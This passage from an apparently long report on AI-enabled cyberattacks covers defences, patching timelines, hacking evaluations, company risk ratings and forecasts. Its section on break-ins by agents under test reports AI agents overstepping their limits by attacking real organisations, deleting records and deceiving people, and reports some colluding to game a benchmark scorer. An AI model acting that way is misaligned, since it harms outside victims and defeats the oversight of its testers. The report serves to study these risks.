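AI companies can close attackers' accounts, as Anthropic did with the 832 accounts it studied and Google did with the accounts of the people behind PROMPTFLUX. To find attackers, many companies use classifiers, programs that score requests and replies for signs of misuse, but attackers' requests are rare among those of ordinary programmers. Suppose one coding request in 10,000 comes from an attacker, and a classifier catches 95% of attackers' requests while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it would flag 95 malicious ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct.

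A company therefore can't sensibly close an account over a single flag. It learns more from the account's whole history, because thousands of repetitive requests to test exploits look more suspicious than any one of them. Neely (2026) argues in *When command and control moves into model APIs* that a ban on malicious use matters in practice only if the company can recognise suspicious patterns, distinguish them from legitimate security work and act in time.

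Some developers also restrict their strongest models for finding flaws to approved users, such as companies that maintain widely used software. This gives defenders a head start until somebody releases an equally capable model without the same restrictions.

None of these measures works on an open-weight model that attackers run on their own hardware, so the model's developer has to prevent misuse before release. But attackers who use open-weight models often depend on a company to run them. LAMEHUG, for example, used an open-weight model through Hugging Face, which could have cut off the malware's access.

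| Measure | Malware that calls an AI service | Malware that brings its own model | Agent on the attacker's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing accounts | Works | No effect | Works only if the agent uses a service |
| Searching files for keys and prompts | Works | Can find prompts | Seldom finds anything |
| Watching the victim's network for AI traffic | Works on machines that don't normally use AI | Can catch the model being copied | No effect |
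| Patching, separating networks, limiting credentials, watching behaviour | Works | Works | Works |

### Less time to patch

Patching a flaw does less to stop an adaptive agent than it did to stop WannaCry, because the agent can look for another flaw. Patching still removes one way in, and Lee (2026), in *Securing the unpatchable in an age of AI-driven vulnerabilities*, considers it the best option wherever it is possible.

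Patching is hard because organisations now have to do it so quickly. Suppose a company installs a fix on its machines at a steady pace over 30 days. The table shows its exposure, measured as the average time a machine stays unpatched after attackers have a working exploit.

| Attackers have an exploit after | Company finishes patching after | Machines unpatched at that point | Average exposure per machine |
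|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 30 days | 33% | 1.7 days |
| 2 days | 30 days | 93% | 13.1 days |
| 2 days | 7 days | 71% | 1.8 days |

(The third column gives the share of machines still unpatched when the exploit appears.)

When attackers take two days instead of 20 to exploit a flaw, the company's exposure rises almost eightfold. To bring it back to roughly the earlier level, the company has to finish patching in a week instead of a month. If attackers need only ten hours, as with the flaw in Marimo, the company has to finish in about four days.

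According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations on 1 December 2026 to patch even faster, within hours, and to expose less to the internet. It did so after two AI models solved the hardest hacking exercise built by the AI Security Institute. There are also many more flaws to patch. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that the Linux kernel project alone fixed over a thousand flaws in one month, and that large technology companies were fixing hundreds in a single update.

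Few organisations can test and install all of that within hours, and a faulty update can bring down the systems it was meant to protect. Since attackers exploit well under 1% of published flaws, it makes sense to start with the flaws they are already using and with machines reachable from the internet. But an organisation that waits for evidence of exploitation is relying on someone else being attacked first, which was safer when attackers worked through their targets by hand.

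Dick O'Brien of the security company Symantec goes further in Coker (2026), *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era*. He argues that organisations should assume attackers will exploit their flaws, and should move beyond patching to limiting the damage. Symantec sells products for this, but the arithmetic supports his advice, since even the company that patches in a week has 71% of its machines unprotected when the exploit appears.

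### Limiting what an intruder can reach

Dividing a network into separate groups limits how far malware can spread, even if defenders don't know which flaw it will use. If the Toronto researchers had divided their 33 machines into three sealed groups of 11, the worm could have reached only ten other machines instead of 32. A real company needs some connections between groups, and an adaptive attacker will look for them, but defenders can focus their monitoring there.

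Lee recommends separation especially for equipment that its owners can't patch, such as medical devices and the control systems of chemical plants. These machines usually communicate with only a few others, so their owners can block all other traffic. Lee also suggests putting a firewall in front of them that recognises and blocks attempts to exploit known flaws. Defenders must keep the firewall's information about those flaws up to date, so they face some of the same time pressure as with patching. Lee warns that when a machine is cut off completely, staff and contractors often reconnect it for convenience, and temporary connections tend to stay in place.

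Limiting credentials is at least as important. The cloud takeover that followed the Nx attack took up to three days, so a stolen token that expired after an hour, or gave access to only one project, would have been much less useful to the attackers. ARTEX's rapid tests of a stolen Amazon account would also have achieved little if the account had few permissions. Agents also make forgotten credentials more dangerous. According to the NCSC, a key that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

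Monitoring behaviour remains useful because malware has to do certain things whatever code a model writes. Ransomware, for example, has to change many files. Cisco Talos' *Sorry, I can't help with that* (2026) argues that this favours defenders, because they need to notice an intruder at only one step. If an intrusion takes 20 steps and defenders have an independent 10% chance of noticing each, they will notice at least one 88% of the time.

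Agents produce a lot of noticeable activity, and the NCSC and Google both find current frameworks easy to detect. But this only helps victims who are monitoring their systems and can respond quickly. Attackers using ARTEX, which was reportedly used to break into the European Commission in October 2026, can reach privileged accounts within hours, so an alert that nobody reads until the next morning is too late.

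Cisco Talos also summarises a test by the American agency CISA, whose hackers attacked two critical infrastructure organisations. One failed to detect or contain them. The other spotted the first attempts quickly and isolated the affected systems, so CISA had to continue the test as if its hackers had already got in. From there, they took over that organisation's network as well. Quick detection evidently kept the hackers out at first, but the organisation still needed stronger internal defences.

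### Defenders' own AI

AI has helped defenders most clearly in finding flaws. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said it was enabling people to find and fix them "faster than ever", and pointed to the thousand Linux fixes. In early November 2026, officials had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Defenders may have fixed many of the flaws before attackers could use them, or attackers may not have got round to them yet. But users who don't install a fix are worse off, because attackers can study the fix.

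The evidence on using language models to investigate attacks is more mixed. Cisco Talos tested 66 combinations of models and reasoning settings on security work and found that none was clearly best. More reasoning did not reliably improve the analysis and sometimes made it worse. Talos warns that a very capable model may take half an hour to analyse a single log, while one attacker using ARTEX got deep into a network in fifteen minutes. For now, such a model is better suited to working out what happened than to stopping an attack in progress.

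Safeguards meant to stop attackers can also hinder defenders. A defender who uses a model to investigate malware has to show it malicious code and ask what the code does, and the model may refuse. Cisco Talos argues that refusals can slow or halt an automated investigation, and that security teams should be able to set their own limits. Cisco sells security products and stands to gain if customers want that control, but the problem is real, because a refusal may delay a defender during a break-in by the same few minutes that it delays an attacker.

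Defenders have made the least progress with AI that acts on its own. Few companies will let an agent disconnect their servers while it might still lock itself out, as the smaller defending model did in tests by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues. David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. An attacker can profit from an agent that fails on hundreds of networks and succeeds on a few, but a company has only its own network to experiment on.

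## What do cyber capability evaluations measure, and what do they miss?

A cyber capability evaluation gives an AI model a hacking task in a controlled setting and measures how far it gets. The best models of late 2026 do extremely well. Two from OpenAI took over the most secure network that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had built for such a test. These evaluations are less useful for predicting what attackers can do with cheaper models and better tools, or how an attack would go against an actively defended network.

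### Short puzzles

The simplest test is the capture-the-flag challenge, a type of puzzle from hacking contests. The tester hides secret text, the flag, in a system with a weakness, and the model passes if it retrieves the text. These puzzles are cheap to run and easy to mark, and each tests a narrow skill, such as breaking weak encryption.

AISI has a set of 95 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published by AISI, reports that no model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives slightly later scores of 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. Mythos Preview's two scores differ by 4.4 percentage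 points, while GPT-5.5 leads it by only 2.8, so these results are weak evidence of which of the two models is better.

The newest models can solve nearly all of the short challenges used to test them. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that OpenAI's model solved 20 of the company's 22 short challenges at least once. When every leading model passes a test, evaluators can't use it to determine which model is more dangerous.

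Puzzles also don't test whether an attacker knows when to give up on a target, because every puzzle has a solution and it makes sense to keep trying. Real attackers have to make that decision, since most servers on the internet have no flaw that a given attacker can use. The agent that Unit 42 watched in May spent its whole session on servers it couldn't break into.

### Flaws in real software

Other tests use real software. In ExploitBench, a model receives a known flaw and has to write a working exploit for it. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). But a model may have read about older flaws during training, so OpenAI built a second set from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two zero-days without being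 asked to look for them.

Irregular's FrontierCyber is closer to what an attacker faces. The model gets a goal to achieve against current software or hardware, with no planted flaw and no attack path worked out in advance.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |

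Astra found several zero-days in the process, including one in a widely used database system that would let an attacker run commands on the server. An exploit for a common browser was less impressive because Irregular had switched off one of the browser's main protections.

Below Elite, the difficulty levels, which reflect what experts expect to be hard, don't seem to predict how well these models do. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on the three lower levels, and Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. The failures are also difficult to interpret because nobody planted a way in, so some of the unsolved challenges may have no solution.

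### Cyber ranges

A cyber range tests whether a model can carry out a long series of steps. AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts.

A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had finished it in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, that improvement could easily be luck. But the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a range involving industrial equipment that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

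Both ranges were weakly defended, and AISI had built a route through each. It then spent five months on Zero Energy, a harder range with no planted route. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. The network has separate zones for office work, management and research, and its machines run protective software. The model starts with a connection to the network but no account, and must gain administrator control of the research systems.

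AISI announced the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The times and costs below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
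| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models devised experiments to learn how the protected services worked, and they built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this on its earlier ranges. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) summarises AISI's long list of caveats. Nobody responded to alerts. AISI had turned off one group of Windows protections because it worked badly on simulated machines, and the software lacked the latest updates. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users. AISI had intended the models to break into the outer machines first, but a mistake in the router's settings let them reach protected systems without doing so.

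The router mistake makes Zero Energy easier to attack than its designers intended, but perhaps not easier than a typical company's network. Real networks contain mistakes that their owners don't know about. AISI staff found several in a test version of their own research platform when they spent two weeks searching it with leading models.

A bigger limitation is that all the runs took place on one network. Twelve successes in a row are excellent evidence about Zero Energy, but they give little indication of how often GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed against other well-protected networks. Irregular's CyScenarioBench covers ten different scenarios. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once in nine of them, with an average success rate of 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

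### How long a task can a model finish?

Some evaluators combine a model's results on many tasks into a single number called a time horizon. They estimate how long an expert would need for each task, work out how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and find the length at which it would succeed, say, 80% of the time. AISI gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a time horizon of 16 minutes, measured in the expert's time. The model itself might be faster or slower.

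In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The horizon would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. The second estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures time horizons for software engineering, and its results imply a doubling time of about 4.2 months.

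Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then rose well above the trend and close to the limit of what AISI could measure. The longest task in AISI's test set takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. If a model never fails at the longest tasks, AISI can't tell from the results whether its time horizon is 12 hours or far longer.

AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of the budget on its ranges. Without the limit, the models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a figure. The human times are also uncertain, because AISI timed experts on a little over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the others.

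### The companies' thresholds

AI companies use tests like these to decide which precautions a model needs. OpenAI's highest level of cyber risk is called Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which is enough:

- The model can find zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them, without human help.
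- The model can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol at High, one level below Critical. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model OpenAI rated Critical, and GPT-6.2 Astra later received the same rating. AISI said the results from Zero Energy supported both decisions.

Irregular's results fit the rating less well, because Astra solved no Elite challenges and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. But OpenAI also had evidence from tests led by its own experts, in which Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and took control of the computer. One browser and one operating system don't really amount to "many" critical systems, so OpenAI has a better case under the second condition. Zero Energy comes close to meeting that condition, although an unmonitored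 network is only partly hardened.

A company may gain from describing its product as dangerously powerful, but the rating also led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and restrict its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

The other companies' ratings are hard to compare with OpenAI's. According to Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude 4, the company's safety policy had no formal threshold for cyber capability. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework set one at the point where a model helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional severe harm. Google found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached a lower, early-warning level but not the threshold itself.

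### Weaker models, better harnesses

Companies apply these thresholds to their own strongest models, but many known attackers used other models. LAMEHUG queried an open-weight coding model, and the attackers who broke into ten organisations with Cairn used models from Zhipu and DeepSeek.

The Toronto worm is the clearest sign that testers can underestimate weaker models. With a good harness, a model small enough to run on a single graphics processor took over most of the Toronto team's test network. Guan and colleagues cite four earlier studies that had dismissed models of this size. Such models do have serious weaknesses, including repeating attacks that have already failed, forgetting passwords they found earlier and losing track of which machine they are connected to.

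The earlier testers may have been right about how the models performed in their tests, but it was a mistake to treat failure with one harness as a limit of the model. This is also true of commercial models. Claude did far better at network attacks after Singer and colleagues added Incalmo.

Elicitation means getting a model to perform its best in a test, and it takes time and money. AISI uses a simple harness to measure time horizons so that it can compare new models with old ones. This is sensible for tracking progress, but it underestimates what a determined attacker could do. Even on the ranges, where AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit.

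Open-weight models are also catching up with closed ones. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) puts the gap in July 2026 at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three new ranges. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, and anyone could download Kimi by November. After about five months, restricting access to a model like Mythos 5 could no longer keep that level of ability from attackers.

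Malware as simple as LAMEHUG needs none of these models, so we learn very little about it from progress on the hardest ranges. A more relevant test would measure whether code from a cheap model runs the first time on an unfamiliar machine, with nobody to fix it. Raz and colleagues came closest to this test with their ransomware prototype, but they tried only two models on three machines.

### Defenders, retries and stealth

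AISI warned in April that its ranges had no active defenders and didn't penalize models for setting off alarms. The results therefore probably overstate how dangerous the models would be to a company with a good security team. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that the attacking agents they tested did far worse against defenders. Zero Energy did have automatic protection, which the models overcame, but the median run took more than 15 hours. That would have given a security team plenty of time to intervene if it had noticed the attack.

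Many organisations have nobody watching at night, though, and attackers can look for those. For such victims, an undefended range may be fairly realistic.

A success rate for single attempts can understate a model's ability. A model with a 30% chance of completing a range on each attempt has a 97% chance of completing it at least once in ten attempts, if the attempts are independent. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per run, ten runs would cost less than $1,700, which many criminals could afford. However, attempts on the same target may be far from independent, as they were for the Toronto worm. Testers should therefore report the results for each target as well as the average.

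AISI and other testers usually switch off a model's safeguards, so they measure what the model can do rather than what it will do for a criminal. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes the model as much harder to trick into helping than GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI tested attempts to get round the models' safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for Sol. If refusals were independent, a criminal who tried ten times would still have a 59% chance of getting at least one answer from Astra, although the account might attract attention before the tenth try.

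Few evaluations test stealth, but Irregular's do. On its short challenges about attacking networks and exploiting flaws, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100%, up from 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But on challenges about evading detection, it scored 52%, compared with 51% for the older model. The set has only 22 challenges, so this is weak evidence. It does fit what investigators have seen of attackers' agents, which work fast and leave a lot of traces.

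Persistence gets even less attention. Zero Energy ends when the model obtains the administrator's credential. A spy would then have to find the right documents, copy them without anyone noticing, and perhaps stay in the network for months. Evaluators have begun to publish costs, but only for the model's work on a target that somebody else has chosen. An extortionist also has to pay for failed attacks and collect the ransom.

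AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker on Zero Energy. That would take another controlled trial like the one by Aguirre and colleagues, and newer models made that trial's results out of date within months.

### Break-ins by agents under test

In the summer of 2026, AI companies found that some of their own test agents had broken into real organisations. These break-ins are some of the best evidence of what agents can do against real systems, and no evaluator would have been allowed to cause them on purpose.

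The largest incident began on 8 July, when OpenAI started testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that involve exploiting software flaws. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on an unusually persistent internal model. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traces it to some benchmark tasks that were unintentionally impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for a way to make the automatic scorer mark them as solved. They soon learned how to produce the right answers but believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them.

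METR concluded that the agents broke in mainly to find out how the scorer worked, whereas The Decoder had described the break-in as an attempt to steal the benchmark's solutions. METR understands that OpenAI had never built the check the agents were guarding against, so the agents could have cheated successfully with the answers they already had.

This is a problem for benchmarks in general, because an agent that cheats can get a high score without having the ability the test is supposed to measure. The agents in the incident also divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. METR found that the group reached milestones no agent could have reached alone, and a test of one agent at a time would not have predicted this.

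METR's account also has limits. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and left much of the reading to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and eventually found four incidents involving seven test runs, all in exercises built by Irregular. Anthropic's instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

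| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used a login from one of them to enter a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared its fictional target's name, copied user data and deleted records |
| Internal research model | Broke into outside organisations' accounts, then stopped when it realised that they were real |
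| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task |

Anthropic first treated these cases as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept describing the internet as a simulation. It later judged that the models had dismissed strong evidence that the internet was real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Its pre-release tests had not led it to expect misbehaviour this serious. Anthropic also missed the Opus 4.6 incident in its first search, which covered 141,006 test runs. It found no other cases as serious in a second search of about 481 million transcripts.

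*This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (Centers, 2026) also links Irregular's misconfigured networks to tests for Meta and OpenAI. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

AISI also had an incident, which its security team discovered on 28 July when it noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that agents under test had acted against real people and organisations. According to RANE (2026), the agents ran on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and had tried to deceive some of those people. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, so this time the connection was not the result of a configuration mistake.

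McKerchar argues in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that the Hugging Face break-in was more about containment than about attackers. Better isolation would have prevented most of these incidents. But the agents also got into systems whose owners had set up their own defences and did not know a test was under way, and no cyber range can reproduce those conditions.

The agents had advantages that most attackers lack. Their safeguards were off, and at OpenAI hundreds of them worked together on a budget that few criminals could match. Nobody has published how many agents tried to attack real systems and failed, so the incidents can't be used to calculate a success rate.

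### Changes that researchers have proposed

AISI wants future ranges to include active monitoring and people or software that respond to attacks as they happen. It also plans to track how AI-driven penetration tests perform on real systems. Both would help show whether the recent results hold outside a laboratory. Results on a defended range will depend heavily on how good the defenders are, so AISI would need to test each model against the same defenders.

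Guan and colleagues call for thorough testing of open-weight models as well as closed ones. Their results suggest that testers should include small models and give them the best harness they can build. But a harness good enough to reveal the danger is also useful to attackers, which is why the Toronto team withheld most of its own.

Testers could also state more clearly what an agent is allowed to attack. None of Anthropic's four prompts specified which systems were in scope. In simulations by AISI, GPT-6 Astra attacked open-source projects outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when an extra line prohibited it, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. At the lower rate, a test with 10,000 agents would still produce about 40 such attacks, so the agents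 also need to be properly isolated. Anthropic now requires outside testers to meet security standards before they run its unreleased models without safeguards, and OpenAI has promised to recommend controls to its testing partners.

OpenAI and Anthropic have added tests of whether an agent will go outside its task when it gets stuck. OpenAI gave agents very hard tasks and a tempting target nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol went after the target in 56% of tests without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. (noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 48.2% for Sol, from OpenAI's later results.) Astra's perfect score is hard to reconcile with its behaviour in AISI's simulations, so a single test of this kind isn't enough to judge a model by. In Anthropic's version, Mythos 5 was willing to do serious harm about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. They did so only after correctly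 stating that the environment was simulated, so it is unclear what they would do in a real one.

METR has proposed that companies keep systematic records of such incidents and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. Anthropic has since agreed to let METR examine its four cases for at least eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the incidents. These investigations currently depend on an invitation from the company. METR admits that when it drafted and edited its findings on OpenAI, it considered that harsh criticism might discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators. It stands by its conclusions, but investigators wouldn't have to weigh that risk if companies were required to give them access.

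## How have forecasts of offensive capability fared, and how should they change?

Public forecasters have been fairly good at predicting what attackers would use AI for, but worse at predicting how soon it could work unsupervised. Many of their forecasts are hard to score because they lack a probability, a deadline or a clear test of whether the event has happened. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) came closest to avoiding this problem, with two dated assessments that use a fixed vocabulary for likelihood.

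### The NCSC's two assessments

In January 2024, the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* predicted that over the next two years AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of attacks by improving techniques attackers already had. Lindy Cameron, who then ran the centre, called the change "evolutionary not revolutionary", according to Greenberg's *NCSC Warns Ransomware Threat to Rise with AI*.

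Predicting more attacks is safe in most years. The NCSC made a riskier forecast in a table of how much AI would help different attackers with different tasks. It expected the largest gains in phishing and other ways of tricking people, and little or no gain in lateral movement. Few of the banned accounts in Anthropic's sample used Claude for lateral movement, which fits the forecast but doesn't prove that the help was poor. By August 2025, however, a criminal had used Claude Code to move through victims' networks. Soon after the forecast period ended, the trial by Yu and colleagues found that testers with AI reached the internal network far more often than those without it. The NCSC's forecast for lateral movement was probably right for 2024 but wrong by the end of the two-year period.

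The NCSC also misjudged what attackers would need. It expected sophisticated uses of AI to remain limited to groups with good training data, expertise and money, and thought AI could write malware that evades security filters "only if it is trained on quality exploit data". APT28 used an off-the-shelf coding model in LAMEHUG, and the attackers who breached ten organisations with Cairn also used ordinary commercial models. The NCSC did allow for a "realistic possibility" that these requirements would matter less as better models spread.

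The NCSC's 2024 assessment assumed no major breakthrough in AI. AISI dates the recent fast growth in AI hacking ability from late 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Whether the NCSC's misses can be excused depends on whether those models count as a breakthrough. The forecast would have been easier to score if the NCSC had defined "breakthrough" beforehand.

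The second assessment, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, came out in May 2025. Its most important prediction was that "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" were unlikely to be developed by 2027. This was wrong in the laboratory by December 2026, because OpenAI's Astra models had taken over the Zero Energy range, whose design the NCSC had reviewed, without human help. The field evidence is less clear. Google reported that exploit_agent worked without a human in the loop, but somebody set it up and apparently chose French targets. Attacking unpatched websites also may not count as "advanced".

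On the scale that British intelligence analysts use, "unlikely" means a probability of roughly 25 to 35%. Events with that probability should happen about three times in ten, so one such miss doesn't show that the NCSC's judgement was poor. In the next sentence, the NCSC wrote, without giving a probability, that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop". That claim is harder to defend, because Cairn's operators often gave their agents a one-sentence instruction and left them to work alone.

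Much of the rest of the NCSC's forecast has held up well. It expected skilled attackers to experiment with rapid changes to malware, and Google found PROMPTFLUX the next month. The NCSC also expected criminals to adapt AI tools made for penetration testers, as they did with ARTEX. It predicted improved versions of existing techniques rather than new kinds of attack. The evidence for that last prediction comes from the NCSC itself, which described the latest attacks that way in November 2026.

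### AI 2027 and other forecasts

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, imagines AI becoming superhuman by the end of 2027. It predicted that by late 2025 the leading company's model would be "a good hacker", because training in coding and web browsing would also teach it to hack. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) judged that models were very strong at helping human hackers, but that it was unclear how good they were alone. Test results later in 2026 largely removed that doubt.

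The same authors calculated that AI had progressed at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. This figure is weak evidence about hacking, because it averages measures as different as revenue and computing power. Coding ability is more relevant, but the result depends on which of their curves is used. Progress in the length of coding tasks AI can complete was 1.04 times as fast as in one version of their model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the graph they first published, which contained an error.

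Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, made more specific predictions for the scenario, including that China would steal the leading American company's best model in early 2027, which is still to come. He also drew on anonymous polls at AI security workshops, where most respondents expected a state to steal a leading American model before 2030. People who attend such workshops are probably more worried about theft than other security professionals.

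Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* predicted that hacking would make people afraid of AI before bioterrorism did. The prediction was right if judged by the official warnings of autumn 2026, which were about hacking. It was wrong if judged by the concerns of AI companies, because OpenAI and Anthropic had already raised their risk ratings for biology in 2025.

| Forecast | Prediction | Mark in December 2026 |
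|---|---|---|
| NCSC, January 2024 | Advanced uses "unlikely to be realised before 2025" | Right, as far as public cases show |
| NCSC, January 2024 | Little or no help with lateral movement over two years | Right at first, wrong by the end |
| NCSC, January 2024 | AI needs "quality exploit data" to write evasive malware | Probably wrong, though few have measured evasion well |
| NCSC, May 2025 | Fully automated advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027" | Wrong in the laboratory, debatable in the field |
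| NCSC, May 2025 | AI will further shorten the time from disclosure to exploitation, already "days" | Right about the time, AI's share unknown |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | The best model of late 2025 is "a good hacker" | Right, but vague |
| Dean, April 2025 | China steals a leading American model in early 2027 | Not yet due |
| Astral Codex Ten | Hacking scares people before bioterrorism | Too vague to judge |

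Surveys offer a broader check on forecasts of AI progress, though not specifically on hacking. The website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI progress in 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses their answers. According to the AI Futures Project, respondents expected a score of 88% on a well-known coding test by the end of the year, and the best model reached 81%. However, they underestimated AI companies' revenue by a factor of about two. A forecaster who watches only test scores could similarly underestimate how much attackers will use AI.

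### Google's changing verdict

Google has reported repeatedly on attackers' use of AI. In January 2025, it found that hackers had been unable to use Gemini to create novel attack methods, according to Fortune (2025). By November, Google Threat Intelligence Group was describing "a new operational phase". Its vice-president wrote more cautiously that attackers were "experimenting with deploying" AI-enabled malware (Joyce, in *Recent advances in how threat actors use AI tools*).

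In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group had not yet seen state-backed groups achieve "breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape". In May it described "industrial-scale" use of AI. In September it found that advanced attackers were starting to use agents (Mitchell, 2026, *Google warns cyber attackers are moving to agentic AI*). In November it reported full automation of the path from finding a flaw to exploiting it. Google's companion post, *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), promoted its own AI defence product.

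These verdicts could both have been true in the same month. In February, Google was judging whether state-backed groups had changed the threat as a whole, while in November it was describing what one unnamed operator had automated.

Google could also see more of what attackers were doing. The January 2025 report covered attackers' use of Gemini, while Google Threat Intelligence Group's May 2026 report also drew on break-ins investigated by Mandiant. In February 2026, the group wrote that it had seen no evidence of attackers using the agent abilities advertised in criminal markets. Anthropic had disclosed an espionage campaign three months earlier that was run largely by an agent, but those attackers used Claude. Finding exploit_agent also took some luck, since its operator left a server exposed. Google analyst Kelli Vanderlee was careful to tell Information Age that exploit_agent was the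 first example "that we identified".

Publication lags behind events too. Google first saw HONESTCUE in September 2025 and described it in February 2026. The main case in *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (Riley, 2026), a password-collection campaign that took under six hours, dated from the second quarter of 2026 but became public in September.

Even so, most of the change between February and November was probably real, because better visibility can't explain attacks made with tools that didn't exist in February. ARTEX appeared only in the summer, and the known Cairn break-ins happened in August and September. In another August campaign, described by Information Age, attackers used language models to test known flaws in PaperCut's print-management software, compile lists of targets and attack hundreds of organisations. The first fully automated intrusion could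 still have happened months before Google found one. Investigators could check this by searching their 2025 records again with current methods.

### From the laboratory to the field

Another way to forecast is to measure how long attackers take to do what researchers have already demonstrated.

| Laboratory demonstration | Nearest field case | Interval | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlackMamba, March 2023 | LAMEHUG, seen by Google in June 2025 | 27 months | Fair: both query a model while running |
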